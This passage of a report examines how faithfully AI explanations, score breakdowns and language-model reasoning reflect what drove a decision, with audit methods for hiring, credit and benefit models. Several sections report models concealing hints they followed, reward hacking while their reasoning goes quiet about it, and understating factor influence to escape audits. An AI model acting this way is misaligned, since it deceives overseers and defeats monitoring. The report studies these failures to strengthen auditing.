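If the model is right 50 percent of the time with the fact and 40 percent without it, the fact influenced at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent, of its correct answers. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never presented either fact as a reason. Using the patient's sex is not itself a fault, since a doctor might well consider it when diagnosing thyroid disease, but a reader of the reasoning would not know that it influenced the answer.

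Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasoned its way to a diagnosis and only then adjusted it for a fact such as the patient's sex. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it where the answer had settled, and added the fact there. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, so the fact had changed what the model wrote without appearing as a reason.

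These results are compatible with those of Dhoot and colleagues, because decoding a hint takes several steps devoted to it, whereas a patient's sex can slightly alter many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be dependable when the influence itself requires enough consecutive steps. They tested four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the biggest current models. Their method gives a rate over many responses and cannot identify which patients' diagnoses the fact affected.

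A preference for one kind of applicant is more like a patient's sex than a coded hint, because it can make the same three years of experience seem slightly more or less adequate without a separate reasoning step. The difficulty of a hiring decision is therefore a poor reason to trust the written reasoning.

### Changing a stated factor

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, a reader can expect a different result for a similar applicant with more experience, and can run the model to check.

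Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a large test of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made yes-or-no judgments about people in real datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained each one. Five other language models then predicted the original model's judgment on a second case that differed in one or two facts, once without the explanation and once with it.

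The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' reasoning instead of their explanations for users.

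Some of this help could come from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. Models' own explanations do seem to contain some information about themselves that an outsider's lack, but an outside model that had seen only the case and the answer could supply most of the predictive value.

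This test also avoids a weakness that Mayne and colleagues see in planted-hint tests, which is that they stop working once models no longer follow the hints. In October 2026, all eleven models tested by Dhoot and colleagues still followed simple hints.

Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. Between about 6 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

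Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least useful overall, with a gain of 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for predictions of diabetes. In the income prediction task, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not. The evidence therefore does not suggest that misleading explanations mainly concealed social bias.

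The score that Mayne and colleagues call a measure of faithfulness tests how well an explanation predicts the model's decisions. An explanation could predict every decision and still describe the wrong steps, because two programs can give the same outputs by different methods. Accurate predictions may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to improve, but not for an auditor who has to establish whether the model used the certificate at all.

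### How training changes the text

How openly a model reports the hints it follows can change during training. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple hint test on successive training checkpoints of OLMo-3, which its developer publishes. After training on example answers, the model concealed 43 percent of the hints it followed, but it often wrote that its own calculation gave one answer and it would go with the one in the metadata. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints but concealed 57 percent of them, and tended to construct a new argument for the planted answer.

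Developers have a reason to want models to reason openly, because reasoning can expose misconduct. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a language model that read o3-mini's reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a good grade in training without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut, the model can learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

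Google observed this in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

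If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, and about 46 of the 126 were. Anyone who judged progress by the words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model's behavior got worse.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures are not rates for Gemini 4 Argon. The report also describes a similar run without visibility of the model's thoughts, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

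Avoiding such pressure may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result from training with a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The model learned to hack while its reasoning described solving the problem honestly. An auditor who relies on written reasoning should therefore ask how the developer trained the model, and repeat the tests after each update.

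### One rejection, two accounts

Suppose the warehouse employer's model also gives each applicant a score, with a pass mark of 70, and the rejected applicant scored 62. An analyst compares the applicant with a reference person who scores 71 and has five years of experience and a current certificate. The analyst changes only these two qualifications and leaves the name on the résumé unchanged. Experience contributes −5 and the certificate −4, which together account for the whole 9-point difference.

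An auditor changes only the name, and the score rises to 72. More experience alone would have raised it to 67, and a current certificate alone to 66. Of the three changes, only the change of name would have reversed the decision by itself, yet the name appears in neither account.

| | Score breakdown | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | With the name unchanged, the two qualifications account for 9 points | The model found both requirements unmet and rejected the applicant under a rule |
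| What makes it look complete | The amounts add up to the difference between the scores | Each step follows from the one before and leads to the decision |
| What would refute it | Repeating the calculation gives different amounts | The model breaks the stated rule in another case, or evidence from inside it shows different steps |
| Why the name is missing | The analyst never varied it | The model never wrote about it |

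The auditor's test affects the two accounts differently. The breakdown remains true, because its amounts are correct for a comparison between two people with the same name. That comparison is too narrow, but the analyst could widen it by adding the name as a factor and choosing a reference person with a different name.

The model wrote that applicants who miss both requirements do not go on the shortlist, but it would have shortlisted this applicant under another name. The auditor could show that the written reasoning was false only because it included a general rule. If the model had claimed less, writing only "three years of experience, expired certificate, reject", the new result would not have contradicted the text.

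Neither account would show how the name affected the score. The name might have lowered it directly, or it might have changed how the model judged the applicant's experience, as the patient's sex changed the reasoning about thyroid disease. Sub-scores for each requirement would not settle this either, since the name could affect them too.

An employer can look for the effect without relying on either account. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 language models with paired résumés, a method economists developed to test human employers. The researchers ran 24,024 paired postings through each model and set the models to always give the same decision for the same input, so random variation could not explain a difference within a pair. The direction of the bias reversed between generations of models, so an employer cannot assume the results for one model apply to its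 replacement.

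## Testing whether a breakdown is true of the model

The auditor in the warehouse case discovered the effect of the name by changing it and running the model again. Researchers measure faithfulness with the same kind of test. An analyst changes part of the input, records the model's output, and calculates how well the explanation agrees with the result. Unlike experiments with human reviewers, this test involves only the explanation and the model.

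### Three measures

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity, which is the error an analyst makes when using an explanation to predict changes in the score:

infidelity = average of [ *I*·*φ* − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the case, *I* lists how far the analyst lowers each input, and *φ* lists the effect per unit that the explanation assigns to each input. The first term is the predicted fall in the score and the second is the actual fall, so lower infidelity is better. If every factor is either present (1) or set to its reference value (0), *φ* is the list of contributions. Suppose a breakdown attributes 6 points of risk to debt, but setting the debt to its reference value lowers the score by only 4. The squared error for that change is (6 − 4)² = 4.

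The other two measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text. They apply to explanations that name parts of the input without giving amounts, such as the sentences that led a model to call a film review positive. If *R* is the set of named parts, then

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* removed)

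Sufficiency is the loss from keeping only the named parts, and comprehensiveness is the loss from removing them. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Analysts can apply both measures to a score breakdown by treating its few largest lines as *R*. DeYoung and colleagues offered the measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

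### Opposite verdicts on the same explanation

Suppose a public agency's model estimates the probability that a benefit claim contains an error. One claim has an address that does not match the agency's records and a bank account that also appears on another claim. The model gives the claim a probability of 0.9, and the explanation is "address mismatch".

One version of the model gives a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the two facts is present, and another gives 0.9 only if both are. Both versions give 0.1 otherwise.

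| | Either fact is enough | Both facts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full claim | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the address mismatch kept | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Address mismatch removed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0 | 0.8 |

The explanation passes on sufficiency and fails on comprehensiveness with the first version, and the results are reversed with the second. All four results are correct. In the first version, for instance, the mismatch is enough to produce the high score, but the score would be just as high without it. The same two kinds of interaction made it hard to choose reasons for a refusal notice.

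Infidelity depends on which changes the analyst tries. The Shapley value assigns 0.4 to each fact in both versions. If the analyst removes both facts at once, the predicted and actual falls in probability are both 0.8, so infidelity is 0. If the analyst removes one fact at a time, the predicted fall is 0.4, while the actual fall is 0 in the first version and 0.8 in the second, so infidelity is 0.16 for both versions. When facts are removed one at a time, the breakdown with the lowest infidelity for the first version gives both facts zero, even though the probability would drop to 0.1 if both were removed.

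Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each have the lowest infidelity for a particular set of changes. For tiny changes to single inputs, the best explanation is the slope of the model at that point. For removing one factor at a time, it is the fall in the score that each removal causes. For removing groups of factors with the weights that KernelSHAP uses, it is the Shapley value. An analyst's choice of changes therefore partly determines which method has the lowest infidelity.

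They also proposed measuring stability by the largest change in the explanation when the case changes slightly. Stability alone is weak evidence that a breakdown is true of the model, because a lender could achieve perfect stability by sending every applicant the same breakdown.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which a different breakdown scores best on each of three measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The example has four factors and a score of 20. Removing each factor alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two largest lines of each breakdown.

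| Breakdown | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The model is ordinary in that adding a factor never lowers its score. But the first breakdown, which perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one factor, is the worst of the three on the other two measures. Its two largest factors alone produce a score of only 1.

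### Which claim to test

Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to three choices built into every such measure: which comparisons to run, what counts as success in each, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form, five of which are shown in the table.

| Measure | Comparisons | Success | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The explanation predicts the change in score | Average |
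| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of factors, all the same size, set to the reference | Groups with larger contributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named factors removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | No factors disturbed, then the top one, the top two and so on | The score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the named factors removed | The score stays high | One comparison |

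Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve have the same criterion for success and differ only in what they compare. Sufficiency has a different criterion, so a good sufficiency result cannot make up for a bad comprehensiveness result.

They consider faithfulness an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of factors does not specify what it claims about the model. "Address mismatch" could mean that the score depends on the mismatch or that the mismatch is enough to produce the score. A list of amounts could predict what happens when each factor changes, or only rank the factors. Applying the requirement therefore means deciding what the explanation claims, and they name three grounds for that decision: the form of the explanation and the question it answers, the rules that govern it, and the purpose it serves. They used the same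 grounds to argue for a reference near the pass mark in refusal notices.

The rival view is that some of the measures are wrong. Shanklin and colleagues quote one study's conclusion that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Sarpong and Commey describe tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which one measure often ranked a method highest and another ranked it lowest. Some of the measures also depended strongly on settings whose effect their inventors had not documented. Sarpong and Commey conclude that analysts should not treat any single measure as authoritative, and should instead use several and report where their results conflict.

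Both views seem right about different disagreements. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different results for the benefit claim because they test different things, and better measurement would not reconcile them. But a measure whose result changes whenever someone adjusts an arbitrary setting is unreliable, whatever it was meant to test. Removing factors can also create inputs unlike any in the training data, and the score may then fall because the input is unusual.

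An auditor should therefore write down the claim first, choose a measure that tests it, and check that the result is stable. Using several measures helps only if the auditor reports them separately, because an average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness does not test any specific claim. All eight measures compare the model's scores on different inputs, so even a perfect result supports a behavioural claim and not a process claim.

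### Bands and categories

Before calculating contributions, someone has to decide how to represent each factor, such as whether to record a person's age as 30 or as "under 50". Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much these ordinary choices matter. Their main dataset covers 46,144 people in Virginia, and the task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year.

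For one person, age's contribution had a magnitude of 0.99 and ranked first. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median in its band, without changing the model or the explanation software. Age's contribution fell to 0.37, and its rank fell to fifth. Both breakdowns still pointed to the model's prediction, so an auditor who checked only the totals would not have noticed the difference.

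This can happen because an exact age may be unusual even when the band containing it is common. If most applicants are under 50, a 30-year-old placed in the band "under 50" looks much like the reference.

In a separate set of tests, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model with ages grouped into five or ten bands. The rank of age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. (Each category of a non-numerical factor is ranked separately, so there are more places than factors.) Where age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. The choice of categories had similar effects. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the contribution of race close to zero.

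A model retrained on banded ages has less information about age, so a smaller contribution from age may describe that model accurately. In the single case, however, the model had been trained on exact ages, and the second breakdown described its response to an age the person did not have. To explain a particular decision, the analyst should calculate contributions from the inputs as the model received them.

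The result for race shows that a low contribution can be misleading, because the breakdown cannot reveal a difference in how the model treats two groups that share a category. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model, which would let an auditor see that the groups had been merged.

### Explanations from an interested party

The choice of bands, references and methods affects a breakdown. An analyst with no stake in the result may not notice how, but an organisation that expects a complaint has a reason to. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations computed after the fact are useful in cooperative contexts, such as a developer looking for faults, but of very limited use in adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may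 contest it.

Their argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. Many explanations are therefore defensible, and the provider can get the one that suits it by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. An outsider who objects cannot show that another choice was the correct one. Several studies have shown that providers can also manipulate attributions deliberately, but the argument does not depend on this.

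Bordt and colleagues show how much room these choices leave:

- They applied four methods to one person's prediction from the same model. SHAP gave a large amount to the first of 12 factors, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.
- On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual, all of the form "the decision would have been different if...".
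- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions but could have quite different SHAP breakdowns even where they agreed.
- On a breast cancer dataset, the breakdowns from a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

The last result is the most troubling for anyone who judges a breakdown by whether it looks sensible, because a model trained on random labels has learned nothing about cancer.

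They also argue that an examiner who can check an explanation does not need it. Even checking whether the explanation relates to the decisions at all requires running the system on cases the examiner chooses, and an examiner who can do that can test directly whether the system treats similar people alike. Seeing the source code and training data would help the examiner rule out crude manipulation, but it would not show that a particular model design was the wrong choice, even if that design happened to produce convenient explanations.

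A breakdown can be wrong even if a decision has no true reason. Once the model, the method and the reference are fixed, each line has a correct value, which an auditor with access can recalculate. The natural remedy is for a regulator or the recipient to fix the method and the reference before the provider sees the results. US credit rules do this only loosely, since their two example methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

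The claim that explanations are redundant also has a partial exception. *XAudit* (2022) studied how many queries an auditor needs to make to a model, and found that explanations significantly reduced the number on average, although the worst cases remained bad. It left audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future work. The reduction is therefore relevant mainly to auditors who can trust the explanations, which they cannot do in an adversarial context.

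People outside the organisation often have less access than either argument assumes. A consumer group, for example, may be able to collect only its members' decisions and the explanations they received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out what such a group could check when each explanation gives a simple rule and a region of similar cases in which the rule should hold. To test a rule, the group needs other cases from the same region so that it can see how often the rule and the model disagree there.

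Such regions are often tiny. If a region includes half the population on each of 20 independent factors, only about one person in a million (1 in 2²⁰) falls inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more cases as the regions shrink, and conclude that checking is often practically impossible when there are many factors. Passing the check would also be only a minimum requirement, because a rule could fit the region and still mislead.

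Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude Shapley values from their analysis because a Shapley breakdown does not come with a region or a rule. This leaves the consumer group with even less to test. The researchers recommend appointing an independent auditor with more access to the model.

### When a language model reports its own factors

The language model that makes a decision may also be the one that explains it. A developer can ask the model to rate how much each factor influenced its answer, then change the factors one at a time to check the ratings. Each check requires running the model several times, so an auditor with a limited budget has to choose which factors to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious choice, checking the factors the model rated as important, can reward a model for giving low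 ratings to factors that influenced its answer.

They set the problem up as a game. The model answers a question and gives each factor a rating *p* from 0 to 1. The true influence of a factor, Δ, is the probability that replacing it would change the answer. If the auditor checks the factor, the software replaces it *n* times and records the share of replacements that changed the answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that share. On average, it comes to

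expected penalty for a checked factor = (*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ) ÷ *n*

The first term is the error in the rating. The second is noise from using only a few tests, which give a rough estimate. This noise adds to the penalty even when the model is truthful. Factors the auditor does not check add no penalty.

Suppose two factors each have a true influence of 0.5, and an auditor has enough money to check only one of them, using three tests. The noise term is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.083. The auditor either picks a factor with probability proportional to its rating or gives both factors an equal chance.

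| Ratings | Penalty if audits follow the ratings | Penalty if audits are uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Zeros (0 and 0) | 0 | 0.333 |

If the auditor chooses factors by their ratings, a model that rates every factor zero is not checked and receives no penalty. If the auditor chooses uniformly, it still checks one factor, and the zero ratings incur a penalty of 0.25 for the error plus 0.083 for noise.

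The zero in the table depends on a convention that the auditor checks nothing when every rating is zero. An auditor could easily drop that convention, but the problem would remain when some factors are noisier than others. Suppose the second factor's influence is 0.9, which makes its noise term 0.03. Truthful ratings of 0.5 and 0.9 receive an average penalty of about 0.049, because the auditor sometimes checks the noisier first factor. With ratings of 0 and 0.9, the auditor checks only the second factor, and the average penalty falls to 0.03.

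The incentive to hide a factor exists only when its influence is strictly between 0 and 1. If replacing the factor always changes the answer, or never does, the tests have no noise and a truthful rating incurs no penalty. In the paper's running example, a hiring question, every influence is 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues write that a rational model would rate all the factors zero in this example, but by their formula truthful ratings would do equally well.

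Rewarding the model for each important factor it reports does not solve the problem, because the model can get the reward by giving small positive ratings to factors that had no influence.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested five models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They first asked the models to rate each factor honestly, and scored the ratings as 1 minus the average squared error. The average scores were 0.965 for mathematics problems, 0.783 for questions about several paragraphs of text, 0.709 for questions about social stereotypes and 0.458 for commonsense questions. Rating every factor 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, which is higher than the models' averages on the last two benchmarks.

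They then used the measured influences to calculate what a perfectly calculating agent would report. When audits followed the ratings, the agent gave a rating of zero to 36.9 percent of all factors even though they had some influence. It rated the other 63.1 percent correctly, but many of those factors probably had no influence, so zero was the right rating. With uniform audits, all its ratings were truthful. Two other scoring formulas gave similar results, which suggests that the choice of audits matters more than the exact penalty.

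Real language models behaved this way mainly when the researchers spelled out the incentive. The models chose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, they almost always switched between hiding factors and telling the truth as the audit rule changed. When they had only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often and adapted to the rule much less. The first result shows little beyond the models' ability to pick the largest number from a list. In games of several rounds with feedback, audits that followed the ratings led to more hiding, but Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect, not of settled behaviour.

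Their remedy is a minimum audit rate for every factor. The auditor spreads part of the budget evenly over all factors and allocates the rest according to the ratings, so the total budget stays the same. With 10 percent spread evenly, the calculating agent's ratings were truthful for about 98 percent of factors.

Reserving ten percent is not always enough. In the example with two influences of 0.5, the penalty for all-zero ratings would be 0.1 × 0.333, or 0.033, which is still less than the 0.083 for truthful ratings. The auditor would have to reserve more than 25 percent. More tests per factor would also help, because they reduce the noise that raises the penalty for truthful ratings. With ten tests instead of three, reserving just over 9 percent would be enough. The formal proof compares truthful ratings only with all-zero ratings, but Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that truthful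 ratings also did better than partly false ones.

A minimum rate is useful even if models never try to avoid audits. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given an interview in which Helen did badly on the mathematics questions and John did well, and it answered that John was good at maths. It rated the influence of gender as 0, but its answer changed when the researchers swapped the genders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named one paragraph as the basis for a different answer, although changing any of the ten paragraphs would have changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues think DeepSeek-V4-Flash was simply mistaken. An auditor who checked only the factors with high ratings would have missed both errors.

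Even uniform audits have the weakness of tests that change one factor at a time. If either of two facts is enough for the answer, the "true" influence of both is zero, and the game rewards a model for a breakdown that scores both at zero. The auditor would have to replace some factors in pairs to detect their joint influence.

The minimum rate also suits audits of organisations, because an auditor who tests only the factors listed in a breakdown cannot discover one that was left out, such as the name in the warehouse case.

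## Which explanation formats help auditors

Auditors need different evidence for different questions. They may want to know whether one factor mattered in a hiring model's decision, which they can test by changing a name and rerunning the model. They may also need to know whether a lender followed its own rule, or whether a welfare agency wrongly investigates one group more often than another. The table lists the format that answers each question most directly.

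| Question | Most direct evidence | What can add to it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the organisation apply its stated rule? | Exact breakdown | Logged inputs and versions | Whether the inputs were true and the rule was sound |
| Did a protected trait matter? | Counterfactual that changes only the trait | Access to the model; estimated contributions, as a hint about what else to change | Whether other factors stood in for the trait |
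| Was this decision wrong? | Logged inputs, compared with the facts | Counterfactual with the corrected input; similar cases; the decisions of equally good models | How the case would have turned out |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Logged inputs and versions | Access to the model | Whether the decision was right |
| Does the system fail for a group? | Outcome statistics for each group | Access to the model, to test new cases | Which part of the system is responsible |

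Estimated contributions, such as Shapley values, do not come first in any row, although they are the usual format for complex models.

### Checking the rule and repeating the decision

When a score is a sum, an auditor can check by hand that the lender applied its rule. An estimated breakdown of a more complex model cannot replace this check. Its amounts are calculated to add up to the score, so they would add up even if the lender had run an outdated version of the model.

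To repeat a decision, the auditor needs the inputs exactly as the model received them, the model version, and the threshold in force that day. For a language model, the log should also contain the prompt, the settings and the output. The auditor can then at least repeat every step that came after the model's output, as Choi did with the stored claims about malware. A repeatable decision may still be wrong, because a false input gives the same result every time.

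### Whether a protected trait changed the decision

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing each decision separately. The audit replaces the applicant's protected traits with those of the favoured group, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again:

shift = score with the actual traits − score with the favoured group's traits

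If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the traits changed the decision.

Barach tried this on census records, using an income above $50,000 to stand in for a job applicant advancing to the next round. The audited model was a logistic regression whose inputs included sex, race and age group. On 14,653 test records, these traits changed 8.0 percent of the decisions. In 0.9 percent of cases, the model rejected someone who would have advanced with the favoured traits. The other changed decisions went the opposite way.

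Barach then compared several ways of picking out the changed decisions. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected traits' share of all contributions, ignoring signs | 0.265 |

The last measure, which comes from a score breakdown, did worse than guessing. An invented example with a pass mark of 60 and a reference score of 65 shows how this can happen.

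| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Protected traits | −30 | −4 |
| Experience | −10 | −24 |
| Education | −5 | +20 |
| Score | 20 | 57 |
| Protected traits' share of all contributions | 67% | 8% |
| Score without the effect of the traits | 50 | 61 |

The traits' share of a score breakdown doesn't show whether they changed the decision, because it doesn't account for how far the applicant is from the pass mark. The traits make up most of applicant A's breakdown, but A would still fail without them, whereas removing them would let applicant B pass even though they are a small part of B's breakdown.

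The size of the shift would also mislead an auditor here, since it is 30 for A and 4 for B. Its high AUC in the experiment has little practical value because an auditor needs both scores to calculate the shift, and those scores already show whether the decision changed. Barach reports that reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55 percent of the people who lost out, compared with 6 percent for a random review. An auditor who had run the model twice for everyone could find all of them by reviewing only the 0.9 percent.

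In one of Barach's cases, the breakdown understates an effect that the rerun measures correctly. The model gave a rejected person 28.1 points and would have given 66.3 with the favoured traits, a shift of about −38. The explanation lists −9.83 for sex, −7.16 for age and −4.52 for race, which add up to only −21.5. Barach's formulas measure the listed values from zero, which is the average after rescaling, but measure the shift from the favoured group. The listed values also come from a simplified linear copy of the model.

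Changing the listed traits does not reveal the effect of other factors that correlate with them. When Barach reversed every decision that changed in this kind of test, women's rate of advancing rose from 8 to 45 percent of men's, still well short of the 80 percent benchmark in the US "four-fifths rule". Barach attributes the remaining gap to factors such as education and working hours, which correlate with sex. If a hiring system does not take sex as an input, the auditor has to change something that hints at it, such as a first name.

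### Choosing which changes to try

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same rejection. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine an applicant who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. Knowing about experience helps him prepare his next application, while knowing about race gives him grounds to contest this rejection. An employer that chooses which to disclose has an obvious reason to choose experience.

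Huang and Grote argue that an applicant has grounds to contest the rejection if they would have succeeded with a different race and everything else the same, even if race was not the main reason. A notice that lists only the largest contributions can therefore omit the one that matters most to the applicant's complaint, as it would for applicant B.

Traits may also matter only in combination. Perhaps being white or being a man would not have changed the result on its own, but being both would have. To rule out discrimination on five yes-or-no traits, an auditor would have to test 31 combinations. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of changes of their own on the model, so that the organisation does not control which changes are tested.

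A counterfactual is sometimes only part of the evidence needed to show discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose rejections for low-skill service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Even if a better test result would have got Behm an interview, someone still had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that the illness was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have such evidence.

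### Whether people can see bias in an explanation

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a small human study with a task close to an auditor's. It used 48 online comments mentioning a racial group, which two language models had correctly labelled as toxic or not. Six annotators saw explanations showing how much each word had contributed to the model's label, and rated from 1 to 5 how far the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with how much the model's prediction actually changed when they swapped the racial group in the comment.

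| Explanation method | Correlation between perceived and measured bias | Average rating for ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting each word, direction hidden | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Deleting each word, direction shown | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input times gradient, size only | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input times gradient, averaged | −0.08 | 2.4 |

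The choice of method seems to matter a good deal, and the explanations annotators found easiest to interpret were among the least useful for spotting bias. Hiding whether a word counted for or against the label "toxic" appeared to help. Four of the six annotators said explanations without this information helped them more because they contained less noise.

With only 48 comments, the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it does not show that explanations helped annotators judge bias better than they would have from the comment alone. Even the best correlation, 0.43, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in measured bias. An auditor who can swap the group mentioned in a comment and rerun the model can measure the effect directly and does not need to estimate it from highlighted words.

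Wang and colleagues also checked whether explanations that scored as more faithful on comprehensiveness and sufficiency were better at revealing bias, and found no clear link. Those measures remove words from the whole text, whereas the bias test replaces one social group with another, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Whether explanations help people judge a case

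*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, published in April 2026, is the largest human study covered here and concerns people who decide individual cases. Researchers from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, using five datasets on card fraud, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and the health of pregnant women.

For each case, participants saw the model's score and the applicant's or customer's data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a chart of the four largest contributions to the score, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The contributions came from one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they treated absent factors. Participants then marked the case as "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

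No version measurably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those in the control, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But the estimates are imprecise. The most favourable, 1.19, is compatible with a true ratio from 0.8 to about 1.7, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit from that version.

Three versions clearly raised confidence compared with no explanation. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.49 times as high with an average case as the reference, 1.55 times with counterfactual references and 1.58 times with the conditional definition. For a participant with a 50 percent chance of reporting strong confidence without an explanation, the conditional definition would raise that chance to 61 percent. The conditional definition is also the one that can credit a factor the model never used.

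The researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Participants' accuracy depended heavily on the model, and they were less likely to decide correctly the further its score was from the truth. But higher confidence is only indirect evidence of this bias, because participants were not measurably less accurate when they had explanations.

The study also compared participants' ratings with standard technical measures of explanations. The version that compared each case only with cases in a chosen range of scores had the most concentrated contributions and did best when the researchers put factors back in order of importance, but participants found it more confusing than average. The version they found clearest draws each absent factor's value separately from the population.

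These participants were case analysts, not auditors, and only five of them reviewed fraud professionally. They judged one case at a time and did not have to find faults in the model. The results are a reason to doubt that contributions help a reviewer catch wrong decisions, but they do not show how useful contributions would be to an auditor with more time and access.

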